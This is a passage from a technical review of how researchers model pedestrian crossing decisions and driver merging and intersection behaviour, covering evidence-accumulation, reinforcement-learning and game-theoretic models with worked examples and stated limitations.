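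Researchers disagree about whether the boundary should fall as the car gets closer, so that people need less evidence when time is running out. Ma and colleagues found that a falling boundary fitted crossing times better than a fixed one. Theisen and colleagues later compared seven models, and fixed boundaries, estimated separately for each condition, did best on two of three criteria. Tian and colleagues reused an accumulation model without refitting it, and it matched human behaviour in fewer conditions than a simpler model with a perceptual threshold. That was a demanding test, but a vehicle on an unfamiliar street would also have to use a model without refitting it.

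Of the 28 publications, 23 share an author with the review, so the reviewers are largely assessing their own work. They do acknowledge weaknesses, however. Most of the publications that estimated parameters used one set of values for all participants, and most did not test the model on data other than those used to fit it.

These six models also omit the driver's reactions. The car follows a fixed path while the pedestrian decides, so the models cannot explain why a driver would brake harder than necessary to get the pedestrian to cross.

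### Putting perception, prediction and choice together

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, built a model in which the pedestrian and the driver each reason about the other. They started from five behaviours that earlier studies had documented and asked which psychological theories a model needs to produce them all. Two are the drivers' short-stopping and priority assertion described earlier, and the other three are pedestrian behaviours.

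- **Yield acceptance hesitation:** a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- **Gap acceptance hesitation:** a pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding.
- **Early yield acceptance:** a pedestrian starts to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

In the full model, each simulated road user goes through the same steps many times a second.

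1. **Noisy perception.** The agent sees the other's position with random error. It knows its own position and speed exactly.
2. **Bayesian filtering.** A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges each new glimpse with what the agent already believed. The result is a range of plausible positions and speeds, and the model draws one at random at each step.
3. **Theory of mind.** The agent estimates how likely the other is to pass first or second. It works out how good each option would be for the other, on the assumption that people tend to do what suits them, and it takes into account how its own next move would change that.
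4. **Long-term value.** For each small change in its own speed or acceleration, the agent estimates how good the future would be if it then passed first, and how good if it passed second. Progress counts in favour, while high speed, hard braking or acceleration, and breaking a priority rule count against. Rewards that come sooner weigh more.
5. **Evidence accumulation.** The agent keeps a running average of each action's value and acts only when one of them beats "change nothing" by a set margin.

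Steps 3 and 4 meet in one formula. The value of an action a is the average of its values under each thing the other might do, weighted by how likely each is:

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) · V(a | b)

The term P(b | a) is the probability that the other road user does b if the agent does a. It accounts for short-stopping, where a driver brakes more than the geometry requires. Suppose a driver is already braking enough to yield. In this invented example, the pedestrian crossing now is worth 0.6 to the driver, or 0.5 if the driver brakes harder, because harder braking is uncomfortable. The pedestrian waiting is worth 0.1 either way. If the pedestrian has a 40% chance of crossing whatever the driver does, gentle braking is worth 0.30 and harder braking 0.26, so the driver brakes gently. But if harder braking raises that chance to 80%, it is worth 0.42, so the driver brakes harder.

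### Which simpler versions fail

Markkula and colleagues built the model up from a simple base and tested 36 versions without noise, each with up to 100,000 parameter combinations.

| Version | What it produced | What it could not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Value only half a second ahead | Yield acceptance hesitation and early yield acceptance | The other three behaviours |
| The same, with theory of mind | Also gap acceptance hesitation, in some versions | Short-stopping and priority assertion |
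| Long-term value, with theory of mind that considers the agent's own influence | Short-stopping, yield acceptance hesitation, early yield acceptance and weak priority assertion | Gap acceptance hesitation |
| The same, with noisy perception, Bayesian filtering and evidence accumulation | All five | |

The second row shows that theory of mind is not enough by itself. A driver who looks only half a second ahead does not foresee that braking now will change what the pedestrian does, so in the example above the chance of crossing stays at 40% whatever the driver does.

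In the third row, the pedestrian perceives the car perfectly and has no reason to slow down when the gap is long enough. When Markkula and colleagues added random error to the values of the actions, pedestrians sped up as often as they slowed down, but adding it to what the pedestrian saw made pedestrians slow down.

### Why an unbiased error makes people hesitate

An error in perception is as likely to make the car seem too far away as too close, but the two errors affect the decision unequally because a car that arrives earlier than the pedestrian expects has very different consequences from one that arrives later.

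Suppose the pedestrian estimates that the car will arrive in 3.6 s, with a standard deviation of 0.8 s. An error of that size is plausible because people can judge distance from how far below the horizon an object appears, and for someone whose eyes are 1.6 m above the ground, a car 50 m away is only 1.8 degrees below it. If they misjudge that angle by 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees), the car can seem 12 m closer than it is, a difference of 0.9 s at 50 km/h. At 25 m, the same error makes the car seem only 3.4 m closer.

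Crossing takes 2.5 s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about an 8% chance that the car will arrive before the pedestrian can finish crossing. There is an equal chance that the car will take longer than 4.7 s, but the extra time does not help the pedestrian, who would have been across anyway.

Waiting for the car to pass takes about 4 s. If the pedestrian would accept a minute's delay to avoid stepping in front of a car that arrives too soon, an 8% risk of doing so is equivalent to about 5 s of delay. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though their best estimate is that they would cross with 1.1 s to spare. With a standard deviation of 0.4 s, the risk would be only 0.3% and they would cross.

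Walking faster also lowers the risk, which falls to 2% at 1.8 m/s, when the crossing takes 1.9 s. The simulated pedestrians who crossed in front of the car walked faster than the true gap required, as studies have found real pedestrians do. The same uncertainty leads pedestrians to slow down to look and then to hurry across.

### Two tests against people

Markkula and colleagues compared the model with two simulator experiments at the University of Leeds, without fitting it to either set of results. They used parameter values that had already produced the target behaviours, excluding values at which the agents got stuck.

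In the first experiment, 60 participants stood at the edge of a virtual road 3.5 m wide and decided whether to walk between two approaching cars. The cars travelled at 25, 30 or 35 mph, 2 to 5 seconds apart, and in half of the trials the second car yielded. Across 7,200 trials, many people crossed early, and more did so when the gap was longer. When the second car yielded, crossings peaked again as it came almost to a halt.

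The second peak makes sense given what the pedestrian sees. The yielding car began to brake 38.5 m away and stopped 2.5 m short. At 30 mph, its time to arrival fell from 2.9 s to about 1.4 s before rising again, so a pedestrian who had not crossed early saw crossing become riskier, then safer. Only versions of the model with both Bayesian filtering and evidence accumulation produced the two peaks.

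The second experiment linked a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator, and 32 pairs of people interacted in 1,280 encounters. The pedestrian stepped up to the kerb when the car was 3 to 7 seconds away, with or without a zebra crossing. Who went first depended on both the time gap and whether there was a zebra crossing, and simulated pairs reproduced that pattern well.

The pedestrians in both experiments were between 19 and 36 years old. In the second experiment, participants were asked to imagine that they were late for a meeting, which discourages politeness. Drivers saw the pedestrian as a set of coloured spheres that moved with the person's body, so nobody could make eye contact. The results support the model's account of movement and priority rules, but the experiments did not test its predictions for older people or for encounters where a look or a wave settles who goes first.

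Markkula and colleagues also list limits of their model. Its simulated drivers assert priority much more weakly than real drivers do, possibly because real drivers speed up partly to shorten the pedestrian's wait, while the simulated drivers act only to further their own progress. With some parameter values, the agents stopped and did not start again, which the researchers attribute mainly to their version of evidence accumulation. Other theories might explain the same data as well or better. The scenarios include only one pedestrian and one car on straight paths at right angles, and the researchers consider even that a formidable modelling challenge.

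### Pedestrians that learn to cross

Another approach is to specify a person's goals and limits and have a computer find the best behaviour within those limits. The approach is based on computational rationality, the theory that people do about as well as their eyes, brains and bodies allow. The computer uses reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually chooses the actions that lead to higher rewards more often.

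*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Yueyang Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a simulated pedestrian who chooses "go" or "not go" every tenth of a second. The pedestrian earns up to 20 points for getting across, loses 20 for a collision, and receives a small penalty for time. The training method also discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so each second of waiting lowers the value of crossing by nearly 2 points.

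The researchers then added two human features. One was noisy vision with a Kalman filter, as in the 2023 model. The other was an aversion to looming, the growth of an object's image as it approaches. The model subtracts c/τ from the reward for crossing, where τ is the estimated time to arrival and c is the strength of the aversion. If c is 20, for example, the penalty is 5.6 points for crossing in front of a car 3.6 s away and 10 points for one 2 s away.

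Four versions of the model were compared using data from 20 people who pressed a button in virtual reality when they felt safe to cross. The last column gives the average difference between the predicted and observed mean crossing times.

| Version | More likely to go when the car is further off in time | More likely to go in front of a faster car at the same time gap | Goes sooner when a slow car yields | Goes sooner when a yielding car stops further away | Average error |
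|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | No | No | No | No | 2.90 s |
| Looming aversion only | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | 0.94 s |
| Noisy vision only | Weakly | Yes | Partly | No | 1.30 s |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.34 s |

Earlier researchers described the second behaviour, a greater readiness to step in front of faster cars, as a bias. Yueyang Wang and colleagues suggest that it is rational given how imprecise human vision is. They suspect that pedestrians' estimates of arrival time are less certain for slow cars, which would make caution worthwhile, but say they cannot fully explain it. One possible cause is that the same error in judging speed is proportionally larger for a slow car. An error of 2 m/s is 29% of the slower speed in their experiment and 14% of the faster one.

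Which behaviour counts as optimal depends on the rewards, which the researchers chose by hand. With perfect vision, the simulated pedestrian crosses as soon as it is safe. A little visual noise makes it wait, but more noise makes it cross sooner again. The researchers found this pattern hard to explain, even though the model's assumptions are all written down.

In a follow-up, *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) let the simulated pedestrian choose a new walking speed at each step and penalised it for the effort of changing speed. Each choice holds until the step ends, because people cannot easily revise a step halfway through. The model balanced time pressure against effort in a way that resembled how participants adjusted their pace to approaching cars. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026),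 brings these studies together and adds a trial in which a pedestrian model derived from the 2023 framework produced more realistic gap acceptance, and smoother braking by the simulated vehicle, than a rule-based pedestrian did.

### Whether the driver yields

In the Tehran equation, the researcher specifies whether the driver yields. A vehicle's software usually has to forecast this, because a pedestrian's next move depends on what other drivers do. In the 2023 model, the driver yields when passing second is worth more than passing first, after subtracting a penalty for ignoring a pedestrian's priority. Game theorists treat the same problem as a contest. In Sequential Chicken, for example, two road users approach in steps, and each chooses at every step whether to slow.

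In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a pedestrian agent and a driver agent together, so that each learned to respond to the other. The setting was a real zebra crossing in Leeds. Each agent earned 40 points for getting through, minus half a point per second, and lost 40 for a collision. The driver also lost 30 points for entering the crossing area without yielding to a pedestrian close to the kerb.

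That penalty equals 60 seconds of delay, so the simulated driver has a strong reason to give way. Real drivers are less consistent, and 27% of those at the Munich zebra crossing described earlier did not slow at all. The penalty applies only when the car comes within 5 m of the crossing. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop even in an emergency, so the simulated driver has to learn to slow down well before the penalty applies.

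The version with human limits on both vision and movement matched the recorded encounters best, and it also did better than a model that learned to copy the recordings. Limits on movement made the speed changes smoother, and limits on vision made both agents more cautious. But the researchers had only 34 pairs of pedestrians and vehicles to work with. They began with 311 pedestrians and 49,167 vehicles. They removed encounters that anyone else might have influenced, which left 77 pairs, and then discarded those in which the two were near the crossing together for less than 6 seconds. Having so few examples put the copying model at a severe disadvantage, and it might well outperform the other model with thousands. However, a copying model can predict positions accurately and still miss how people interact.

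### A pedestrian for busy, multi-lane streets

The models so far mostly involve one pedestrian and one or two cars. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Ruofeng Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a pedestrian model for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, on two- and four-lane streets, with 35 to 45 vehicles on the map.

The simulated pedestrian receives noisy estimates of the distance, speed and acceleration of the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away. It also receives its own speed, the time it has taken so far, the lane it is in and the distance it has left to go. It receives no information about traffic lights.

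Every 0.3 s, the modelled pedestrian chooses to stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. A change of action takes effect about a third of a second later.

**What it is trying to achieve.** The rewards express a trade-off between speed and safety:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaches the other side | +40 |
| Progress across the road | Up to +5 |
| A vehicle hits the pedestrian | −120 |
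| A vehicle comes within 3 m without contact | −3 |
| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Runs | −0.5 |
| Steps back | −0.1 |

Ruofeng Wang and colleagues checked the simulated pedestrian against ten behaviours from the research literature. Before stepping out, it hesitated more in heavier traffic and was more likely to accept longer gaps. Among cars the same time away, it crossed more often in front of faster ones. When a car yielded, the pedestrian set off sooner if the car was slower or stopped further away. While in the road, it sometimes turned back, and it ran or retreated more often when a car was close. It tended to cross in one go when traffic was light and lane by lane when it was dense.

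The evidence for the tenth behaviour, impatience, is weaker. The researchers repeatedly offered the pedestrian a gap that it had at first refused and plotted the share of trials in which it had accepted one so far. That share can only rise over time, even if the pedestrian is no more willing to go than before. Impatience would mean that the chance of accepting each new gap rises. The Tehran data suggested the opposite, though perhaps only because cautious people wait longer.

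Most of these comparisons test the direction of an effect, such as more hesitation in denser traffic, and not its size. The model can therefore match them and still have an unrealistic collision rate. Over 10,000 attempts, the modelled pedestrian got across 82.3% of the time, failed to cross within a minute 10.2% of the time, and was in a collision 7.5% of the time. At that collision rate, a real person who crossed two roads a day would be hit about once a week. CARLA's standard pedestrian, which follows fixed rules, did worse, completing fewer crossings and having collisions in 23.3% of 2,000 attempts.

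The rewards help explain this. Getting across earns about 45 points, a collision loses 120, and standing at the kerb for the full minute loses 12. If the only choices were to cross or to wait the full minute, and ignoring discounting, the best policy would be to cross whenever the risk of a collision was below about 35%. The simulated pedestrian can usually wait for a better gap, so it takes less risk than that, but still far more than people do. The researchers also switched off the vehicles' yielding to pedestrians during training, which made the traffic unusually dangerous.

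They then moved the pedestrian to a map it had never seen.

| Setting | Crossed | Did not cross in time | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New map, no further training | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

The completion rate barely changed on the new map, but collisions rose by about a quarter, and further training removed only part of the increase. In another environment, where traffic was slower and lighter and drivers yielded more, the pedestrian ran and retreated less after further training and simply walked across. A developer could use such training to adapt one model to cities with different habits, provided that the simulated traffic behaves like each city's real traffic.

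The model covers only a single pedestrian at a marked crosswalk. It does not include people who cross elsewhere, follow others into the road or obey a signal.

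## Modelling drivers at merges and unsignalled intersections

A pedestrian who is unsure about an approaching car can wait at the kerb and lose a few seconds, but a driver joining a highway is in a lane that is about to end, and the driver they meet usually has other cars behind. Both drivers are moving fast, and each can speed up, slow down or change lane. They also end up in the same lane, so they have to match speeds as well as settle who goes first.

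Stopping at the end of the ramp makes merging harder. A driver who stops there and then accelerates at 2.5 m/s² needs 10 s to reach 25 m/s, and covers 125 m in that time while the highway traffic covers 250 m. To avoid making anyone brake, the driver needs a gap about 5 s longer than a normal following gap.

### One merge with several solutions

A ramp car travelling at 20 m/s is 120 m from the merge point, and a highway car travelling at 25 m/s is 150 m from it. At these speeds they would both arrive in 6.0 s. If they need to pass the merge point 1.5 s apart and the ramp car goes second, it has to cover 120 m in 7.5 s, so 120 = 20 × 7.5 − ½ × a × 7.5², which gives a steady deceleration a of about 1.1 m/s². If the highway car goes second instead, it has to decelerate at about 1.3 m/s².

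| Who adjusts | Change of speed needed | Speed at the merge point |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp car brakes | −1.1 m/s² | 12 m/s |
| Highway car brakes | −1.3 m/s² | 15 m/s |
| Ramp car speeds up a little, highway car brakes a little | +0.7 and −1.0 m/s² | 24 and 18 m/s |
| Ramp car does all the work by speeding up | +3.0 m/s² | 33 m/s |
| Both brake, each expecting the other to go | −1.1 and −1.3 m/s² | 12 and 15 m/s, at the same moment |

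Either driver can avoid the conflict with ordinary braking, at 1.1 m/s² for the ramp car or 1.3 m/s² for the highway car, and the difference is too small to settle who should yield. If the ramp car brakes, it joins 25 m/s traffic at 12 m/s, which is a problem for the next car behind. If both brake, they are still level after 7.5 s. If neither brakes for the first two seconds, the braking needed rises to 2.0 m/s² for the ramp car or 2.5 m/s² for the highway car.

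Priority rules usually favour the car already on the highway, but highway drivers often make room for a merging car anyway. A useful model has to predict which of the two drivers will brake, and when.

### Critical gaps and lane-change rules

The oldest models leave the decision to the ramp driver, who merges when the gap beside them is longer than their critical gap, the shortest they will accept. Accepted gaps can be very short. In simulations discussed below, researchers used 0.4 s to the car behind (10 m at 25 m/s) and 0.5 s to the car ahead, to match measurements at real ramps.

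In the example the two cars are level, so there is no gap. A critical-gap model therefore has the ramp driver hold back and look for the next gap, and it cannot represent a highway driver who slows to let someone in.

MOBIL, which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, adds the effect on other drivers. The name stands for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". A driver changes lane if two conditions hold:

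- **Safety:** the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit, for example 4 m/s².
- **Incentive:** own gain + p × (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > a small threshold.

Each gain is the change in acceleration the lane change would cause, and p is the driver's politeness. A driver with p = 0 ignores the others, while one with p = 1 gives others' losses the same weight as the driver's own.

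Suppose the ramp driver, still at 20 m/s, is 100 m from the end of the lane and must brake at 2.0 m/s² to stop there. After merging they could accelerate at 1.0 m/s², a gain of 3.0 m/s². The highway driver behind would have to brake at 3.5 m/s², which is within the safety limit. With p = 0.2 the total is 3.0 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.3 m/s², so the ramp driver merges, but with p = 1 the total is −0.5 m/s² and they stay in the lane.

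MOBIL takes little computation and works well for large traffic simulations, but its politeness factor describes only the driver who changes lane. The highway driver responds after the ramp car has moved over, and does not choose beforehand whether to open a gap. Bitar, Solernou Crusat and colleagues (2026), in *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, point out that neither the politeness factor nor a similar factor for aggressiveness gives drivers a way to show these preferences to each other.

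### Kita's merging game

Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, modelled merging as a game between two drivers. Kita had noticed that highway drivers often move to the adjacent lane to let a ramp car in, so each driver's best action depends on the other's. In the model, the ramp driver chooses whether to merge or hold back, and the highway driver chooses whether to give way. Each tries to forecast the other's choice and picks the best response. Kita compared the model with video of a real merging section.

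Kita's project tied the payoffs to conditions such as time to collision, according to the *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1998) in KAKEN, the database of Japanese research grants. The project also extended the model to predict where and when along the ramp drivers merge or move aside.

The table shows a game of this form for the merge above. The payoffs are invented, and drivers yield by braking. A driver who brakes loses one point for each m/s² of deceleration. Each driver loses 10 points in a collision. If both brake, each loses 2 extra points because the conflict remains. The ramp driver's payoff is listed first.

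| | Highway driver gives way | Highway driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp driver merges ahead** | 0, −1.3 | −10, −10 |
| **Ramp driver holds back** | −3.1, −3.3 | −1.1, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither driver gains by switching alone. This game has two obvious equilibria. Either the ramp driver merges and the highway driver gives way, or the ramp driver holds back and the highway driver keeps going. The theory rules out the two bad outcomes, in which both go or both yield, but does not determine who goes first.

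In another equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. The ramp driver merges 28% of the time and the highway driver gives way 74% of the time. Both then brake in 54% of encounters and collide in 7%, which is nothing like ordinary traffic.

The game predicts who goes first when positions and speeds give one car a clear advantage, but not when the cars are level. If the ramp car would arrive two seconds before the highway car, its driver loses almost nothing by merging, even if the highway driver does not react. Merging is then better whatever the highway driver does, so the ramp car goes first.

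*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (2020) uses a game in which one driver, the leader, commits first and the other responds. The game always gives a prediction. In the table, a ramp driver who leads will merge, because the highway driver's best response is then to give way, while a highway driver who leads will keep going. The prediction therefore depends on who leads, which the modeller has to decide.

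Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, kept the two-by-two game but allowed for mistakes. In their quantal response equilibrium, each driver's belief about the other is right on average but subject to error, and drivers are more likely, but not certain, to choose the better option. They fitted the model to 45 minutes of traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Of the 735 cases in which a ramp vehicle passed a highway vehicle in the next lane, they used 397, leaving out those with a vehicle under 10 km/h.

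Allowing for errors does not necessarily remove the ambiguity, because a standard version of this method still gives two stable solutions for the payoffs above. In one, the ramp driver merges 96% of the time and the highway driver almost always gives way. In the other, the ramp driver almost never merges. Arbis and Dixit start the game when the rear of the ramp car has just passed the front of the highway car, and count a driver as giving way if they are decelerating by at least 0.25 m/s² at that moment. Some pairs have probably settled who goes first by then.

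### When the games drive the traffic

A model can fit recorded merges and still cause crashes when it controls simulated cars. *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2021) compares three game-theoretic merging models with a simple safe-gap rule by Gipps. Each simulation lasted an hour and used a three-lane road with a 40 m acceleration lane. The table shows averages over 20 simulations with medium traffic.

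| Model | How the drivers play | Merges per hour | Crashes while merging, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps's rule | No game, and the ramp driver waits for a safe gap | 1,597 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues' game | Once | 1,910 | 427 |
| Yu and colleagues' game | Every 0.3 s | 1,919 | 432 |
| Kang and Rakha's game | Every 0.5 s, with memory | 1,789 | 95 |

The first two games produced more than one crash for every five merges. In the game that drivers play once, they cannot correct a wrong forecast. The game by Yu and colleagues lets drivers reconsider, but its payoffs ignore the end of the lane, so a car can delay until it has to force its way in. Kang and Rakha's *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) includes the remaining length of the lane and gives more weight to later rounds. In a simulation of the longer ramp on Interstate 80, the model produced almost no crashes, and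 its traffic figures were close to the recorded ones.

Some of the crashes come from how Solernou and colleagues set up the test. A simulated car that had not merged by the end of the lane did so even if it was dangerous, whereas real drivers would brake. They also found that simulated cars merged as soon as they could, while most real drivers on Interstate 80 used nearly the whole lane. They advise putting strong safety limits around any such game.

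### How pairs of drivers settle a merge

Recordings of real highway traffic show the cars' positions but not how drivers use the pedals, and researchers can't control the starting conditions. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, therefore put two people at a time into the same simulated merge. Each person saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled one of them with a gas and a brake pedal, without steering. They could not see or hear each other.

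Both cars started in a tunnel at about 10 m/s. The tunnel ended 50 m before the merge point, and the drivers could watch but not act until both cars had left it. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and neither car had priority. After a collision, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds.

The researchers varied which car was faster, by 0.8 m/s, and which would be ahead at the merge point if neither driver acted, by up to 4 m. In every combination, the cars would have collided if neither driver acted. Nine pairs of drivers drove each of the 11 combinations ten times, and 28 of the 990 trials ended in a collision.

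In five of the 11 combinations, the same car went first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. According to the researchers' regression, ignoring a small left–right bias, a driver who would arrive 4 m ahead at the same speed goes first 99% of the time. If that driver is also 0.8 m/s faster, this falls to 87%. When both would arrive together, the faster driver goes first only 6% of the time.

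The faster car seems to be at a disadvantage because it has to start further back to arrive at the same moment. When the drivers gained control, the slower car was usually ahead, and both drivers apparently treated it as first. This is a problem for any model that uses only the difference in time to arrival, which is zero here.

The highway car in the example is faster and 30 m further back, so by the same pattern the ramp car would go first, against the usual priority rule. But the highway car's speed advantage is 5 m/s, six times the largest in the experiment, so this is only a guess.

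The researchers also measured the time until the two cars were no longer on a collision course, which was longest when neither driver had an advantage. The regression gives 1.6 s for that case and 0.6 s when the driver who went first had a 4 m lead.

In the study by Siebinga and colleagues, drivers picked an acceleration, held it, and changed it abruptly when something prompted a new decision. A model that optimises speed continuously would produce smooth curves instead. They conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it stops working. They advise caution about using game theory to predict what drivers will do, but still consider it useful for working out what rational agents should do.

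The results also make it harder to infer driving style from who goes first. An earlier study of congested ramps called highway drivers "rude" if they overtook the merging car and "courteous" if they slowed for it. If starting positions largely determine who goes first, some of the "rude" drivers may just have been further ahead.

### A driver who replans when the risk gets too high

*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) turns these findings into a model in which neither driver works out the other's best move. An earlier version, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), gives the full equations. Each simulated driver goes through four steps.

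1. **Plan.** The driver picks one constant acceleration for the next 6 s. The best plan minimises Σ (v − v_d)² + a², where v_d is the speed they want and a is the acceleration. Avoiding a collision is not part of this sum.
2. **Communication.** The driver sees the other car's position, speed and acceleration, with some error in the speed. Movement is the only signal, so a car that brakes tells the other driver that it may yield.
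3. **Belief.** From the other car's average acceleration over the last 4 s, the driver predicts a range of positions for it, four times for every second ahead. Erratic driving widens the range. If the other car has been switching between +1 and −1 m/s², the range is about three times as wide as for a car at constant speed.
4. **Risk.** The driver compares their own plan with these positions and estimates the probability of a collision. If it rises above a personal upper threshold, they make a new plan that brings it well down. If it stays below a lower threshold for 1.6 s, they go back to the speed they wanted.

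In this model, two drivers on a collision course see roughly the same risk, and the one with the lower threshold acts first. That lowers the risk for both, so the other may never need to act. In one of the nine pairs, the left driver's upper threshold was 0.49 and the right driver's was 0.63, and the left driver did nearly all the braking and accelerating. The thresholds also shift with relative position and speed, since a driver who is behind usually has more reason to act.

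For the ramp and highway cars, this means the more cautious driver adjusts, even though the geometry is the same for both. That driver, who has the lower threshold, may speed up rather than brake if slightly ahead.

Siebinga and colleagues simulated all 990 trials again with the model.

| | Human drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
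| Effect of being ahead on who goes first | Strong | Similar |
| Effect of being faster on who goes first | Strong | Weaker |
| Cars that stopped completely | None | A few |

It also reproduced the held accelerations and the unequal effort within pairs. Most merging models do less, usually describing only one of the decision, the gap or the pedal use. In a simpler version, presented in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, the simulated drivers kept larger gaps at some speeds than at others, although the researchers had not programmed this.

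The complete stops are a failure of the model. In two of ten trials of one combination, a simulated driver accelerated, the other began to brake in response, and the first then braked too. With both cars slowing, the only safe solution was for one to stop. People got into the same situation but recovered or crashed. The model also reacted to differences in speed in the opposite way to people, who changed their speed by different amounts depending on the starting speeds.

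The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers compared the model with the same trials they had used to set each person's thresholds. They based those thresholds on how much the person's speed had changed one second after gaining control. Many drivers acted immediately, so that change already reflected much of the behaviour the model was meant to predict. The model has not been tested on new drivers.

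The experiment was far simpler than highway merging. Participants could not steer or indicate, they had no priority rule, and each merged 110 times against the same partner. The model cannot yet represent a highway driver who gives way by changing lane, the behaviour Kita started from.

### Merging models since 2025

*To Signal or Not to Signal?* adds the option of hiding an intention to merge. A driver joining from the next lane can either signal, which gives the main-lane driver a chance to make room or block, or force the merge without warning. The main-lane driver may be fully attentive, partly attentive or distracted, and may be cooperative or inclined to punish a forced merge by tailgating. In simulations, joining drivers who could choose whether to signal did better than those who always signalled, and the interactions were safer for everyone.

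That safety result is surprising, because in a real merge an unannounced lane change leaves the other driver less time to brake, which can cause a crash. The result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how often drivers are distracted or punitive and how much each outcome is worth. Under different assumptions, hiding an intention might be dangerous. The study also included no human drivers.

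*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives each driver a probability of yielding. In evolutionary games, options that pay better than average become more common over repeated rounds. With the payoffs in the table above, this process would end at one of the two good outcomes. The starting probabilities determine which one, so the estimate of the other driver's style matters a great deal. The model also assumes that the merging car deals only with its neighbours in the queue, and that highway drivers respond to it by changing speed, not lane. The second assumption keeps the game small but excludes the courteous lane changes in Kita's model. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2025), by Zhang, Han and Grammatico, builds a game of this general kind into an autonomous vehicle's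 planner.

### Gaps and creeping at unsignalled intersections

At a junction without lights, a driver on a side road has to find a gap in the main road's traffic. A car 4.5 m long, standing 2 m back from a lane 3.5 m wide, must travel 10 m to clear the lane, which takes 3.2 s if it accelerates at 2 m/s². A car approaching at 50 km/h must then be at least 44 m away. A driver turning into the lane needs a longer gap, because they also need time to reach the speed of the traffic.

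Drivers often creep forward while they wait. A car already rolling at 2 m/s clears the same 10 m in 2.3 s, so the approaching car can be 32 m away instead of 44 m. Creeping also lets the driver see further past parked cars and shows others that the driver wants to go. The approaching driver may then slow down and lengthen the gap. A model with a fixed critical gap assumes that the waiting driver starts from rest and that the approaching car keeps its speed.

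Roundabouts suit gap models better. The entering driver gives way to cars already on the ring, and so faces a single slow stream from one direction. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that paths overlap more directly at intersections, which requires more exact timing. At a roundabout, it is hard to know which cars will leave the ring before they reach the entrance. A car two seconds away is a conflict only if it stays on the ring. A model that treats every car on the ring as staying will make drivers wait too long.

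The survey describes two ways of representing what drivers think about each other. One is a Bayesian game, in which each driver updates a belief about the other while watching them. Suppose a driver gives an approaching car a 50% chance of yielding, and 80% of drivers who yield slow down within the first second, compared with 10% of those who don't. The driver's estimate rises to 89% if the car slows in that second and falls to 18% if it doesn't.

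Level-k models limit how many steps ahead people reason. A level-0 driver ignores the others and goes. A level-1 driver expects that and yields. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield, and goes. The idea is appealing because people probably reason only a step or two ahead. But two level-1 drivers both wait and two level-2 drivers both go, so predictions depend on knowing both drivers' levels, which are hard to observe in a stranger who is in view for a few seconds.

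### Arrival order and priority

At junctions where everybody has to stop, drivers mostly go in the order they arrived. *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (2026) uses this rule as the default, but lets a car go out of turn when another is yielding and leaves a usable gap. The method gives each car an "opinion" between going and yielding, and the opinions of cars with conflicting paths push each other in opposite directions. With four cars approaching a four-way junction, each turning left, turning right or going straight, the method did better than strict arrival order in all 81 combinations.

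The scheme coordinates automated, connected cars, so it does not model human drivers. Two human drivers who stop half a second apart may disagree about who came first, and they have no shared record of arrival times to check.

*Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares the same eight simulated cars with and without a priority road. When there is a priority road, cars on it keep close to their target speeds. Cars on the minor road speed up to clear the junction if they are already there, and otherwise wait. If neither road has priority, the order depends on the cars' positions and how they respond to each other. All eight cars are autonomous and follow the priority rule perfectly.

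People do not always follow a fixed priority rule. Wang and colleagues distinguish legal norms from social ones and note that traffic law often leaves cooperation open. For example, it forbids collisions in a congested lane change but doesn't specify who should make room. In the German study described earlier, people sometimes gave up priority they had under the rule. A model with a fixed rule gets these cases wrong, and they matter in a mixed junction because another road user has to notice the offer to yield.

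Sometimes both drivers hold back, which is one of the outcomes in the payoff table for the merge. *To Signal or Not to Signal?* gives the example of a main-road driver who slows to let a side-road driver out, while the side-road driver stays put. The main-road driver loses speed for nothing, and the side-road driver waits longer than necessary.

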